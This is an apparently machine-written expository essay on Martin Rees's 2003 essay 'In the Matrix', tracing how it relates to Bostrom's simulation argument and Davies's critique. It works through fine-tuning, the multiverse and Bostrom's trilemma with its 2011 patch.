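# Martin Rees's "In the Matrix" and the simulation argument

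## The essay, its author and the debate of 2003

The science website Edge published *In the Matrix*, an essay by the British cosmologist Martin Rees, in May 2003. Rees starts from the multiverse, the idea that our universe is one of many and others may have different physical laws. He argues that if this is right, some universes will contain computers powerful enough to simulate whole worlds, and we may be living in one of those simulations rather than in what he calls "bedrock physical reality".

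The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation. The simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in April 2003, concludes only that at least one of three propositions is true, one of which is the simulation hypothesis. In the same month, the physicist Paul Davies used the prospect of simulated worlds to argue against the multiverse. Rees, Bostrom and Davies all published on nearly the same idea within seven weeks, and Rees and Davies had already been arguing about other universes for some time.

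### Rees and his talk

According to the biographical note that Edge ran with the essay, Rees held a Royal Society professorship at Cambridge, where at thirty he had succeeded Fred Hoyle in the Plumian chair of astronomy. His best-known work was on the formation of galaxies and the giant black holes that power quasars. He was also Astronomer Royal, a British title that dates from 1675 and is now honorary. On 30 July 2025, the British government announced in *Astronomer Royal* (2025) that Michele Dougherty would succeed him following his retirement. *STFC’s Executive Chair appointed as new Astronomer Royal*, from the national research funder UKRI, gives his time in the post as 30 years.

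Rees's essay is the text of a talk, which Edge posted with a video. It is loosely worded, as speech is, with plenty of "as it were" and no references. The site dates it 17 May 2003, while Davies later cited it as Edge 116 of 19 May. Perhaps Edge posted the text first and sent out the numbered edition two days later, but the difference doesn't affect the order of events.

Rees discusses simulation in about five of the essay's fifty paragraphs, between the multiverse and religion. He opens with the composition of the universe (4% atoms, about 25% dark matter, 71% dark energy) and later moves on to the first stars, gamma-ray bursts and the hundred or so planets then known around other stars. He says he takes part in religious practice but doubts that theology can help him with physics. He puts the chance of a really severe setback to civilisation by the end of the century at 50%, and mentions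 a public bet that within 20 years a single act of bioterror, or a single biological accident, would cause a million deaths. It would be unfair to judge the essay as a worked-out philosophical paper.

### Fine-tuning, observer selection and the multiverse

Rees came to the multiverse by asking why the laws of nature permit anything complicated. He says it is easy to imagine laws similar to ours that would produce a universe with dark matter but no atoms, one with hydrogen but no heavier elements, and so no chemistry, or one where gravity crushes everything. Fine-tuning is physicists' term for the apparent fact that slightly different laws or constants would have ruled out life.

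Davies's 2004 review, *Multiverse Cosmological Models*, collects the standard cases. One, which Davies credits to Freeman Dyson, concerns the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. If it were about 4 per cent stronger, two protons could bind to each other. The pair would then decay into deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and in the hot early universe the deuterium would have fused into helium until no hydrogen remained. Without hydrogen there would be no water and no stable, hydrogen-burning stars like the Sun. In another case, if gravity were 100 times stronger, the universe would have collapsed before observers had time to evolve.

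Davies is careful about what seemingly narrow margins such as this 4 per cent prove. Nobody knows the range of values the force's strength could have taken, or how likely each value was, so nobody can turn the 4 per cent into a probability. Deciding how surprising such a figure is always requires some judgement.

Rees conveys the puzzle with a comparison from mathematics. The Mandelbrot set is a pattern of endless, layered detail that comes from a very short recipe. Take a number *c* (a complex number, that is, a point on a plane), start from zero, and keep squaring the result and adding *c*:

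z → z² + c

The set consists of every *c* for which the results never run off to infinity. Rees points out that one could write down similar-looking recipes that describe something boring. He gives no example, but one such recipe is to square a starting point repeatedly and add nothing. The starting points whose results stay within bounds form a plain round disc. He had always found it a mystery why the recipe for our universe should be of the Mandelbrot kind.

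Rees answers this problem by analogy with the Earth's orbit. People used to wonder why the Earth orbits such a convenient star at a distance where water can exist. This is no longer puzzling once we know that millions of stars have planets. Some of those planets were bound to have the right conditions, and life could only have arisen where they did. Rees suggests that our Big Bang is likewise one of many, each with its own laws, and that we find ourselves in one that allows life because we could not exist in any other.

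This last step is observer selection, also called anthropic reasoning. Taken alone, as Davies says, it is close to a tautology, because observers can of course only see a universe that permits observers. It explains something only if there are varied universes to select from. Rees used an everyday example to make the point in a public talk at Stanford University in March 2003. He said that in a large enough clothes shop you will find a suit that fits, according to Chou's notes from the talk in *Multiverse or Universe* (2003). You then don't need to suppose that a tailor made it for you. Rees remarks in the essay that the multiverse likewise undercuts the theological argument from design.

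The comparison with planets has an obvious gap, because astronomers have seen other planets and nobody has seen another universe. Davies (2002) had pressed this point in *Universe or multiverse, that is the question?*, when Edge asked its contributors for the questions that most occupied them. He wondered whether the multiverse was "simply theology dressed up in techno jargon". Rees answered at length in Edge's *Many Universes?* (2002). He imagined a series of horizons. Some galaxies lie beyond the reach of today's telescopes; some are so far away that their light has not yet had time to arrive; some will stay out of sight for ever, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up; and some, perhaps, came from a different big bang. Hardly anyone would deny that the nearest of these are real, and Rees saw no point further out at which it would become reasonable to start doubting it. He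 conceded that critics might call this a slippery slope. The argument does make a decent case that "are there other universes?" is a meaningful question, but it gives no reason to answer yes.

His more substantial claim was that selection can be tested, as the example of Earth's orbit shows. An orbit's eccentricity measures how stretched it is, with 0 for a perfect circle, and life could cope with at least 0.1. Suppose that all eccentricities from 0 to 1 are equally common and that selection only rules out orbits life could not tolerate. The chance of Earth having an eccentricity below 0.00001 would then be at most one in ten thousand, so if we found such a value, we should suspect that something other than selection had made the orbit so round. In general, if selection is the full explanation, our universe should be typical of the habitable ones and no more finely tuned than life requires.

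Physicists have applied this method to the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space, which would prevent galaxies from forming if it were too large. Davies reports calculations that put the observed value at about a tenth of the largest value compatible with life, roughly what a random draw would give. That is mildly encouraging for Rees. But the result assumes that every value was equally likely, and Davies makes that assumption only for illustration. Rees himself had said that the method needs a theory to supply the probabilities.

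### What string theory seemed to add

Rees had suspected for about 20 years that our universe was not unique. By 2003, and "particularly" in the previous year, string theory had come to seem like a source of the many different universes that observer selection needs.

String theory is an attempt to describe all particles and forces in a single framework, and its equations work most naturally in ten or eleven dimensions of space and time. We notice only four, so the others must be curled up too small to see, much as a hosepipe looks like a line from far away because the distance around it is too small to make out. Physicists had hoped that the equations would allow only one way of curling up the extra dimensions, but they allow a great many, with several hundred variables involved. Each stable arrangement (a "vacuum state") fixes which particles exist, what they weigh and how strongly they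 interact. Davies cites an estimate of more than 10^500 such states. Rees reports a claim by Leonard Susskind, a string theorist at Stanford, that there could be more possible types of universe than there are atoms in ours.

Susskind named this collection of possibilities the landscape. The John Templeton Foundation's *Multiverse and String Theory* (2005) traces the idea to a paper by Shamit Kachru, Renata Kallosh, Andrei Linde and Sandip Trivedi, which gave strong arguments that string theory has a vast landscape.

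A multiverse needs some process that makes the possible universes real, and cosmologists looked to eternal inflation for one. In this theory of Linde's, space as a whole goes on expanding at enormous speed while bubbles of calmer space form within it. Each bubble is a universe, and each can settle into a different vacuum state. What we call laws of nature would then be, in Rees's phrase, "parochial by-laws in our cosmic patch". None of this had direct evidence, and Davies noted that string theory had no clear-cut experimental predictions. Rees called the ideas speculative but "firming up". When asked at Stanford what he would bet on the multiverse, he said his dog, while Linde offered his life.

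### From Bostrom's draft to Rees's essay

Bostrom's argument had been circulating for two years when Rees spoke. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, dated the original version to May 2001 and a revision to November. On 1 December Bostrom (2001), in *New website*, told an internet mailing list that the paper was finished and had its own site, and that the list had already discussed an earlier version that had "leaked".

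The British press covered the argument in the summer of 2002. *Life's a sim and then you're deleted* (Brooks, 2002) described it in *New Scientist* on 27 July, and *If life is just a game, who's the programmer?* (Highfield, 2002) described it in the *Sunday Telegraph* on 18 August. The finished paper, *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003), appeared in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in April 2003.

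Davies's article, "A Brief History of the Multiverse", appeared in the *New York Times* on 12 April, some weeks after he wrote it. On 26 March, sharing the Stanford stage with Rees and Linde, he told the audience to expect it that Friday, but Chou noted on 10 April that it had still not come out.

On 16 May the *Times Higher Education Supplement* published *Playthings of a higher mind*, a popular version of Bostrom's argument (Bostrom, 2003) that opens with the film *The Matrix*. The film's first sequel reached cinemas that month, which no doubt helps explain Rees's title as well. Rees's essay appeared online the next day. On 7 June the Cambridge cosmologist John Barrow published an article in *New Scientist* about how the inhabitants of a simulation might notice flaws in it.

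### Was Rees answering Bostrom?

The text of "In the Matrix" gives little support for reading it as a reply to Bostrom's paper, although the dates invite that reading. Rees never mentions Bostrom and does not take up any of his three propositions as such. He does credit Susskind for the number of possible universes, and Seth Lloyd, a physicist who had worked out the ultimate limits of computers, for how powerful a machine might become. He introduces the simulation idea itself as something that "struck me recently".

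"Recently" seems to be accurate. In his 2002 Edge reply to Davies, Rees mentioned a conjecture that a future laboratory might create a universe by imploding matter into a small black hole, and he asked whether ours might be the result of such an experiment. This is close to the later idea, but it involves a physical universe and no computer. Simulation was apparently not yet part of his case for the multiverse. He took it up within the next year and a half, when he could have read about it in a national newspaper or *New Scientist*, or heard about it in person.

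The best evidence that Bostrom and Rees met in person is the Stanford symposium "Universe or Multiverse?", held in March 2003, about seven weeks before the essay appeared. The John Templeton Foundation sponsored it, and only fourteen scientists and philosophers took part. Carr, who edited the proceedings, *Universe or Multiverse?*, lists both men among the speakers in his preface, along with Davies, Susskind, Linde and the physicist Max Tegmark.

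Both men spoke there, but they may not have discussed simulations. Bostrom's chapter in the proceedings is titled "Observation selection theory and cosmological fine-tuning", which suggests that he spoke about something else. Davies is the more likely source. In *Living in a Simulated Universe*, Barrow summarises Davies's argument that simulated worlds discredit the multiverse, citing both the *New York Times* article and the paper that Davies delivered at the Stanford workshop. If Barrow's note is right, Rees could easily have heard the argument from Davies that week. Chou's notes on Rees's fifteen-minute talk at the public evening include the Mandelbrot set and the clothes shop but nothing about simulation.

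Rees could also have encountered the idea without Bostrom or Davies. Barrow writes that people had "long recognised" that advanced civilisations could simulate universes with conscious inhabitants, and he cites his own book from 1992. Barrow worked at the same university as Rees and had spoken at a meeting on anthropic arguments in Rees's home in August 2001.

Rees is not known to have said where he got the idea, so his source can only be inferred. He probably did not arrive at it entirely on his own, because he had just spent days in a small meeting with Bostrom and Davies. But nothing in the essay requires us to read it as an answer to Bostrom. If Rees was answering anyone, it was more likely Davies, because the two had been debating the multiverse in public for over a year and Davies had just claimed that simulated worlds make it absurd. Rees accepts both the simulated worlds and the multiverse.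 Yet he does not mention Davies's argument either, and Davies wrote one of the admiring tributes that Edge printed above the essay.

Rees certainly knew Bostrom's work soon afterwards. He presented a television series for Channel 4, which CosmoLearning's *What We Still Don't Know?* (2004) dates to the following year. In one programme, according to IEET's *Are We Real?*, he explained Bostrom's hypothesis using interviews with cosmologists and philosophers. A report that November by the news agency AFP, published in Business Recorder as *British scientists think deep thoughts* (2004), attributed the idea to Rees and Barrow and left out Bostrom.

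## Rees's argument and his verdicts

Rees gets from the multiverse to the thought that we may be "artificial life" in three paragraphs of talk. Put in order, his steps are these:

1. There are many universes, and their laws differ.
2. In our universe, and certainly in some of the others, life could become far more complex than human brains.
3. Complexity means information-processing power, so the most complex things of all may be "hyper-computers", perhaps working almost at the physical limits that Seth Lloyd had calculated.
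4. Such computers could simulate a large fraction of an entire universe.
5. One universe could contain many of these computers, each running many simulations, and simulations would then outnumber universes.
6. If simulations outnumber universes, we are probably in one of them.

### What he argues for and what he assumes

Rees gives real arguments only for the multiverse and for the growth of complexity. His case for the multiverse rests on fine-tuning and string theory. His case for growing complexity is that the Sun is less than halfway through its life, so evolution has at least as long ahead of it as it took to get from single cells to us, and life that spread beyond the Earth could have far longer. This shows that there is time for much greater complexity, but not that it will develop. One reason for doubt is that Rees himself gives even odds of a severe setback this century.

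The multiverse helps Rees's argument because, with enough universes, someone will build the computers even if we ruin our own chances of doing so. Rees doesn't say this explicitly, but it seems to be the main thing the multiverse adds, since he says the potential exists "even in our universe".

Rees asserts without argument that complexity means computing power. Later in the same talk he uses "complicated" to mean having layers of structure, and says that an insect is more complicated than a star, though an insect has little computing power. This difference hardly affects the argument, which only requires that some advanced beings build very powerful machines.

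He also asserts that those machines could simulate a large fraction of a universe. "Fraction" is sensible, because a computer is only part of its universe and could hardly store a fully detailed copy of the whole. The bigger gap in his argument is between being able to simulate worlds and actually doing it. Rees describes what the computers could do and then asks what follows "if these simulations exist".

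Rees comes closest to giving the simulators a motive when he says that advanced beings could "rerun the past", which he calls a new kind of "virtual time travel". He means a reconstruction rather than a loop in time, and it would let them explore where they came from. This would at least explain why a simulation should contain people like us and not just galaxies. But beings in a universe with quite different laws would be reconstructing their own history, which would look nothing like ours. So the remark fits best with simulators whose world resembled this one, and we may not need other universes to account for them. Rees doesn't discuss how they would recover enough detail about the past.

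### Would simulations outnumber universes?

Rees says they would "if one universe contained many computers making many simulations". That is too quick. Suppose that a fraction *f* of universes contain the right computers, and that each of those universes runs *N* simulations on average. There are then *fN* simulations for every universe, and the simulated share of all worlds is

fN / (1 + fN)

If one universe in a million has the computers and each of those runs a billion simulations, *fN* is 1,000 and about 99.9% of worlds are simulations. If each runs only a thousand, the share is about 0.1%. For most worlds to be simulations, *N* has to be large enough to make up for the universes that have no computers. Rees gives no figure for *f* or *N*.

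Rees compares the number of universes with the number of simulations as if both were finite, but the comparison is harder still if there are infinitely many universes, as he thinks there may be. He refers anyone worried by such an infinity to Georg Cantor's theory of transfinite numbers, in which two infinite collections are the same size if you can pair off their members one to one. This is why there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. If an endless list of universes had ten simulations in each, you could pair the first universe with the first simulation, the second with the second, and so on, so by Cantor's standard neither would outnumber the other. Physicists could compare them in some other way, for example by taking larger and larger finite samples, but the answer may then depend on how they choose the samples.

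The move from "most worlds are simulations" to "we are probably in one" also rests on an unstated assumption that we should treat ourselves as typical members of the whole population, simulated and unsimulated together. In the 2015 article *Is Our Universe a Fake?*, Robert Lawrence Kuhn, who presents the American television series *Closer to Truth*, quotes Davies making it explicit: "assuming we're just typical observers". Kuhn's own list of five premises for the simulation argument leaves this one out.

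Rees can hardly object to the assumption, because he relies on something similar when he expects our universe to be typical of the habitable ones. But applying it requires counting observers, and Rees counts worlds instead. A real universe might be infinite and full of inhabitants, while a simulation might cover one planet, so a thousand small simulations could easily hold fewer people than one large universe.

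### Whether simulated people would be conscious

This counting matters only if simulated people have experiences. In 2003 Rees took it for granted that "some minds can evolve to the stage that they can create other minds", though oddly he said in the same sentence that we don't understand the gulf between mind and matter at all.

He was more cautious when Kuhn asked him whether a computer could simulate human-level consciousness. Rees replied that the answer might take a superhuman intelligence to find and "could be forever beyond our capacity". His book *On the Future* (2018) also leaves the matter open. In *On the Future by Rees*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes a passage in which Rees considers whether intelligent machines would be conscious or "zombies", which would behave intelligently but have no inner life.

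This doubt weakens the argument more than Rees acknowledges. We are conscious, so if no computer program can be, we are not programs, however many simulations exist. (Our brains could still be outside the computer, as in *The Matrix*, but that is a different scenario.) On a simple reckoning, the chance that we are simulated can't be higher than the chance that simulated people are conscious. Someone who puts the chance of consciousness in simulated people at 50% shouldn't put the chance that we are simulated any higher, even if simulations outnumber universes by trillions to one. Rees's "likelihood" in 2003 therefore depends on simulated people being conscious, a condition he didn't state.

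### What he concluded in 2003

Rees is more confident in some of his conclusions than in others, and newspaper accounts tend to leave out these differences. He calls the multiverse "an attractive idea" and considers it speculative but worth taking seriously.

In his firmest wording, a little later, Rees says that once you accept the multiverse, and accept that some universes have immense potential for complexity, it is "a logical consequence" that some will have the potential to simulate parts of themselves. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on accepting the multiverse and is only about potential. It also isn't strictly a matter of logic, since it requires that great complexity brings the ability to simulate worlds. Still, the claim is hard to resist if the multiverse is varied enough and such simulation is physically possible anywhere.

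Rees calls it likely that we are simulated only *if* simulations outnumber universes, and he never says that they do. Elsewhere in the essay he just says that we "may be a simulation". It would therefore be wrong to report him as believing that we probably live in a computer.

Finally, he says that we don't know "where reality stops and where the minds and ideas take over", or what our place is in the ensemble. He describes a "sort of infinite regress", in which simulations contain computers that run further simulations. In a finite universe the regress would have to stop if each world needed less memory than the one running it. Suppose, for illustration, that the first computer had 10^90 bits of memory and each level had a thousandth as much as the one above. Thirty levels down, only one bit would be left, and only levels well above that would have room for people. Rees's universes may be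 infinite, in which case this limit need not apply. But his point about our ignorance doesn't depend on infinite nesting, because even with two or three levels, the inhabitants might have no way to tell which one they were on.

### The designer comes back

Rees says that the possibility of a "supreme, or super-being" who made us blurs the line between the natural and the supernatural, and between physics and idealist philosophy, which holds that reality is fundamentally mental. He asks whether we could be "ideas in the mind" of such a being. George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century idealist, thought something like this about the physical world and God. The resemblance is limited because a simulated world would run on a machine, which would be a physical object in its maker's universe. The maker might be an ordinary creature in that universe, even with miraculous powers over us.

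This is in tension with the start of the essay, where Rees recommends the multiverse partly because it undercuts the theological argument from design, since nobody had to choose our laws for our benefit if many varied universes exist. But if most observers live in simulations, somebody probably did choose our world's laws. Rees doesn't comment on this reversal.

I don't think it amounts to a contradiction.

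The theological argument was supposed to lead to a creator who needs no further explanation, but simulators would need one because they must have evolved somewhere. Selection among many universes could provide that explanation. Bostrom makes much the same point in Kuhn's article, where he says the simulation hypothesis implies "a weaker form of a creation hypothesis". He says the creators could change anything they liked about our world, but they "wouldn't need unlimited or infinite minds".

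Rees does lose his explanation of the fine-tuning we observe. He said the constants suit life because we could only find ourselves in a universe where they do. In a simulation, they suit life because a programmer put them in. If the programmer copied them from a natural universe, selection still explains them indirectly. If the programmer made them up, it doesn't, and we no longer have any reason to expect our universe to be typical of habitable ones. Davies goes further and argues that physics learned inside a simulation can't support a multiverse at all.

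### The 2004 television series and Lloyd's objection

Rees took the idea to a much larger audience in the Channel 4 series *What We Still Don't Know*. He presented its three programmes, but David Malone read the narration, according to the website Open Culture. The narration went further than Rees did.

Before the broadcast, Jonathan Leake, science editor of the *Sunday Times*, quoted some of Rees's lines in *Is Life All Just A Dream?* (Leake 2004). In this version, Rees says that within a few decades computers have gone from simulating simple patterns to creating detailed virtual worlds. If the trend continued, we could imagine them simulating worlds as complicated as ours. He then asks whether what we take for the universe could be "some sort of vault of heaven rather than the real thing". Leake adds that Rees would stress that this was just a theory. Rees told the news agency AFP nearly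 the same thing, in the report that Business Recorder carried.

In these quotations, Rees only extends a trend in computing and says nothing about simulations outnumbering universes. The trend is enough to raise the question of whether we could be in a simulation, but it gives no reason to think this is likely.

The publicity made bolder claims than Rees did. A text reposted in *What We Still Don't Know Documentary* (2009) promises the "logical steps" that led cosmologists and philosophers to a "shocking conclusion", but the conclusion is only that we can't safely dismiss the *Matrix* scenario. The cosmologist Andrew Jaffe complained on his blog that the series had turned into a bizarre and false claim that science was pointing towards a creator. He quoted the narrator's statement that the scientists' "own discoveries were pointing them toward an intelligent designer", and objected that none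 of the participants had claimed anything like that. The complaint is fair as far as Rees is concerned, because his talk of a supreme being in 2003 was conditional and he had offered the multiverse as an alternative to design.

Jaffe was less fair to Bostrom, whose hypothesis he described as the old idea that we are brains in vats or simulations in some super-computer. Bostrom distinguishes the two, because in his scenario the brains are simulated too, so there is no vat.

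Leake's article also carried an objection from Lloyd, whose work on the limits of computers Rees had cited the year before. Lloyd said that a computer able to simulate the universe would have to be unimaginably large. He said that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic novel in which a computer designs the Earth, was a great book, "but it remains fiction".

Rees had already granted much of Lloyd's objection when he spoke of computers "far beyond" any we can conceive. An unimaginably large computer could still be possible, and our universe sets no limit on what could exist in a bigger one. A simulation could also leave out most of the universe. The objection is stronger against the claim that simulations are numerous. Rees's argument requires a great many of them, and there may not be many if each one takes a colossal machine.

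A related difficulty is that Rees says in his essay that gravity completely moulds anything as big as a planet, so that no internal structure survives. Yet he suggested in an interview with VICE that a galactic civilisation could build computers "on a planetary scale". The two remarks are compatible if the computer is a swarm of smaller parts or is in a universe with weaker gravity, but he doesn't say which he means.

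Leake also cited Descartes against the idea, saying he "famously came down in favour of existence" with "I think, therefore I am". Dvorsky (2006), in *Martin Rees tackles the simulation argument*, pointed out that this doesn't rule out a simulation, because Descartes's dictum shows that the thinker exists, and a conscious person in a simulation exists too.

### Later statements

Rees returned to the counting argument in 2013, in an article for the *Telegraph*. In the long extract in io9's *Astronomer Martin Rees explains how posthumans will colonize space*, he suggests that other universes, with a longer history than ours or with laws that favour intelligence more, may already contain super-intelligences. They could create virtual worlds "vastly outnumbering the 'real' ones", so he concludes that "perhaps" we are artificial life. In 2003, he had used the 
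phrase "the likelihood is" instead of "perhaps" when he drew a conclusion from the same comparison.

According to HuffPost UK's *'We May Be Living Inside A Computer Simulation' Says Lord Rees*, he used almost the same words at the Wired 2013 conference in London, after admitting that it was "unwise" to speculate about the far future. *Is our universe real?* (2013), in Cambridge's student newspaper *Varsity*, reported him as postulating that post-humans "have already evolved elsewhere", but omitted the "maybe" that qualified this claim in the *Telegraph*.

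Rees is less enthusiastic in interviews. He told Kuhn that the idea was "a bit flaky, but a fascinating idea", and that the real question was how powerful computers could become. Astronomers already simulate collisions between galaxies because they can't experiment on real ones, and he thought it "not crazy" that far-future computers might simulate a fairly large fraction of a world. He told VICE that the idea that we live in a simulation was "pure science fiction", then added that it was not against the fundamental laws of physics. These two remarks are compatible, since physics allows many things that will never happen.

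In *On the Future*, Rees again imagines posthuman hypercomputers simulating a universe as complex as ours, and says that perhaps we are in such a simulation. He calls this a wild speculation, and this time he doesn't argue that simulations would outnumber real worlds.

Rees treats the multiverse differently in the same book. In the extract published in Nautilus as *The Fourth Copernican Revolution* (2018), he calls it "highly speculative" but "exciting science", and is almost confident enough to bet his dog on it. He says that within fifty years physicists may have a unified theory that experiments support and that covers the first instants of the Big Bang. If that theory predicted many big bangs, he argues, we should take the prediction seriously even without seeing the others, just as we trust Einstein's theory about the insides of black holes. He suggests no comparable way to find out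 whether we live in a simulation.

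## Bostrom's trilemma compared with Rees's argument

Bostrom supplies the numbers missing from Rees's argument. He estimates how much computing power it would take to simulate people and works out what share of all people would then live in simulations. His argument requires only one universe, with the physics we already know.

### Consciousness and computing power

Bostrom starts by assuming substrate-independence, the idea that a computer running the right program would be conscious. He doesn't argue for it, but he needs only a modest version, which holds that copying the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses, would produce experience. He doesn't have to claim that any machine that behaves like a person is conscious. Chemicals smaller than a synapse may matter too, provided they affect experience only through the brain's computations.

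Philosophers still disagree about whether a computer can produce consciousness. Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that it can only simulate it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) answers this general kind of objection by arguing that anyone who thinks consciousness depends on some physical structure must specify that structure, which a simulation would then have to include. If Lerchner is right, both Bostrom's argument and Rees's fail.

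Bostrom then estimates the cost. One method, based on the retina, suggests that a human brain performs about 10^14 operations per second, and another, based on synapses, suggests 10^16 to 10^17. He multiplies these figures by 100 billion people, 50 years per person and 30 million seconds per year, and gets 10^33 to 10^36 operations for the whole mental history of humanity. A simulation of that history is what he calls an ancestor-simulation. (His figures actually multiply to about 10^34 to 10^37, but he says that even an error of several orders of magnitude would make little difference.)

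Bostrom cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10^42 operations per second, assuming only known design principles. Even if simulating human history takes as many operations as the top of the corrected range, such a computer could simulate it more than 60,000 times every second. Bostrom calls a civilisation "posthuman" when it has most of the technology that physical law and resources allow, and it might build a great many of these computers.

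### The formula and the three propositions

Bostrom's formula uses three quantities. *f_P* is the fraction of civilisations at our level that reach the posthuman stage. *f_I* is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations and able to do so. *N_I* is the average number that each interested civilisation runs. Multiplying them gives the number of simulated histories for every real one, so the fraction of people who live in simulations is

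f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

The 1 in the denominator represents the real history. Population doesn't appear because Bostrom assumes that a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one.

Suppose that a tenth of civilisations become posthuman, a tenth of those are interested in running simulations, and each interested civilisation runs 1,000. There are then ten simulated histories for every real one, and 10/11 of all people, about 91%, live in simulations. If each interested civilisation runs a billion instead, the share is 99.99999%.

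Since *N_I* could be enormous, the simulated share can stay low only if *f_P* or *f_I* is tiny. If *N_I* is a trillion, for example, most people live outside simulations only if *f_P* times *f_I* is below one in a trillion, which means that at least one of the two fractions must be below one in a million. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level reach a posthuman stage.
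2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor-simulations.
3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

Bostrom's formula by itself shows only that almost all people with experiences like ours might live in simulations. To draw a conclusion about us, he uses an indifference principle: if a fraction *x* of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no evidence about which kind you are, you should believe to degree *x* that you are simulated.

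Bostrom compares living in a simulation to carrying a stretch of DNA that *x* per cent of people have and that has no noticeable effects. Until you take a test, you should be *x* per cent confident that you carry it, even though the carriers all have different lives and personalities. He also points out that if nearly everyone lives in a simulation and everyone bets on living in one, nearly everyone wins.

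The principle is narrower than the old and troublesome rule that you should treat all hypotheses as equally likely when you have no reason to favor one. It applies only when you know the make-up of a population but don't know which member of it you are.

### The 2011 patch

In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) reported a mistake in the original reasoning. The formula can give a badly wrong result if the civilisations that run simulations have much smaller populations than the others.

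In a hypothetical case with two civilisations, one dies out after 100 billion people have lived in it. The other reaches the posthuman stage after only a billion people and then simulates its history ten times. Half of the civilisations become posthuman and each of those runs ten simulations, so the formula gives 5/6, or 83%, as the share of people who are simulated. But only 10 billion people are simulated and 101 billion are real, so the true share is 9%.

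One of the two repairs Bostrom and Kulczycki offer is to assume that the populations don't differ by an astronomical factor. They show that a limit of one million is enough. If civilisations that run simulations typically had 100 billion people beforehand, those that don't run simulations would need an average of more than 100 million billion to break the argument. A world of 20 billion people would take some 100 million years to reach that total. The assumption seems safe, since a species would probably have died out or become posthuman long before then.

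Their other repair is to count only people at our point in history. They suggest ranking people by how close their birth was to the making of the first one-megahertz processor. Each history has exactly one person with rank one billion, however long it lasts, so a civilisation that lasts millions of years without running simulations adds no more people of that rank than any other.

*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* reports serious errors in both repairs, found in an attempt to write them in formal logic. It corrects the errors but argues that the results are much less impressive than they first looked, partly because the English versions describe magnitudes in vague and misleading terms. Anyone who uses the trilemma should therefore say how small "almost no" is and how many simulations they are assuming.

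### How likely Bostrom thinks a simulation is

The trilemma doesn't establish which proposition is true. At the end of the 2003 paper, Bostrom suggests dividing our confidence "roughly evenly" between the three, which would put the chance that we live in a simulation at about a third. He gives the same advice in *The Simulation Argument* (2003), his own posting of the newspaper article, under a subtitle that describes the probability as "quite high". In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris cites a 2005 piece by Bostrom for a figure of around 20%.

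In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) assigns the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but now avoids a specific figure, which he says could suggest false precision. He adds that many people who accept the argument think it obvious which of its three propositions is true, but they pick different ones, so many of them must be overconfident.

### Counting people and counting universes

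Counting worlds, as Rees does, can give a very different answer from counting people. If one real universe has 100 billion people and 100 simulations have a million people each, the simulations outnumber the real universe by 100 to one but contain only about 0.1% of all people. Someone counting worlds would then be 99% sure of living in a simulation, while someone counting people would be 99.9% sure of not living in one.

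Bostrom's method of counting people is better here than counting histories, because the question is which person you are. The mistake he and Kulczycki corrected was a milder case of the same problem, since it also came from counting histories without checking how many people were in them.

The multiverse also supports Rees's conclusion less than it seems to. With enough universes, simulators almost certainly exist somewhere. But if the extra universes are like the original ones, they add real and simulated people in the same proportion. For example, if 1% of people in one universe are simulated, 1% are also simulated across a million universes like it.

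Extra universes can change the fraction of people who live in simulations if a few of those universes have far more computing power than the rest. Suppose only one civilisation in a billion runs any simulations, but each one that does runs 10^15. The average is then a million simulations per civilisation, and nearly everyone lives in a simulation. Then either almost no civilisations become posthuman or almost no posthuman ones run simulations, yet we still probably live in a simulation. Bostrom allows for this, since he says only that *at least* one of his propositions is true. He also notes that the more simulations each interested civilisation runs, the rarer such civilisations must be to keep the simulated fraction low.

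The best case for Rees's use of the multiverse is that universes with other laws might permit much larger computers than ours does. But the simulations would also have to contain people whose experiences resemble ours. We know that our world has hydrogen, chemistry and long-lived stars, so we can rule out living in a simulated world without them. Bostrom says he concentrated on ancestor-simulations because the method is more solid there, and that it is less clear whether any indifference principle applies to observers who differ greatly. Rees would need a reason to think that beings in distant, computer-rich universes run a great many simulations of worlds like ours, and he doesn't give one.

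*Simulations all the way up!* (2026) argues from fine-tuning to simulation without Rees's appeal to a multiverse. It claims that atheists who find the constants of nature surprisingly favourable to life should take this as a reason to believe that we live in a simulation.

### A conditional and a disjunction

Rees asserts that if simulations outnumber universes, we are probably in a simulation. Bostrom asserts that at least one of three propositions is true. Bostrom's disjunction can also be written as a conditional, because "at least one of A, B and C is true" is equivalent to "if A and B are both false, then C is true".

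The more important difference is how much each "if" assumes. Rees's assumes that simulated worlds are in the majority, and once we grant that, there is little left to dispute except whether we are typical. Bostrom's concerns whether civilisations survive and whether they want to run simulations. He then derives the large number of simulations from his estimate of computing power.

Bostrom's argument has consequences even for someone who is sure that we don't live in a simulation. Such a person can accept Rees's conditional and conclude only that simulations don't outnumber universes. Accepting Bostrom's trilemma also commits them to believing that almost all civilisations like ours fail to become posthuman, or that almost all posthuman civilisations don't run ancestor-simulations. Bostrom infers that our descendants will almost certainly never run one unless we already live in a simulation.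 If we ever did start running them, that would be strong evidence that we were in one.

### Where Rees stands on the three propositions

Rees's gloomy forecast for this century doesn't commit him to the first proposition, that almost no civilisations reach a posthuman stage. He gave even odds of a severe setback, which is much less than extinction. Even if every such setback were fatal and every civilisation faced those odds once, half would survive. For almost none to survive, the risk would have to recur. An even chance of a fatal setback every century would leave only about one civilisation in a million after twenty centuries.

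Rees seems to reject Bostrom's first proposition, at least for our own species. In an interview with Clark and Hornsby (2020), in *The Future Prospects for Humanity*, he said it was "most unlikely that humanity will wipe itself out completely", though he expected a "bumpy ride" through this century. The proposition could also be true without extinction, for instance if technological civilisation collapsed and primitive societies carried on indefinitely. But Rees told the interviewers that our remote descendants might be "even more marvellous" than we are.

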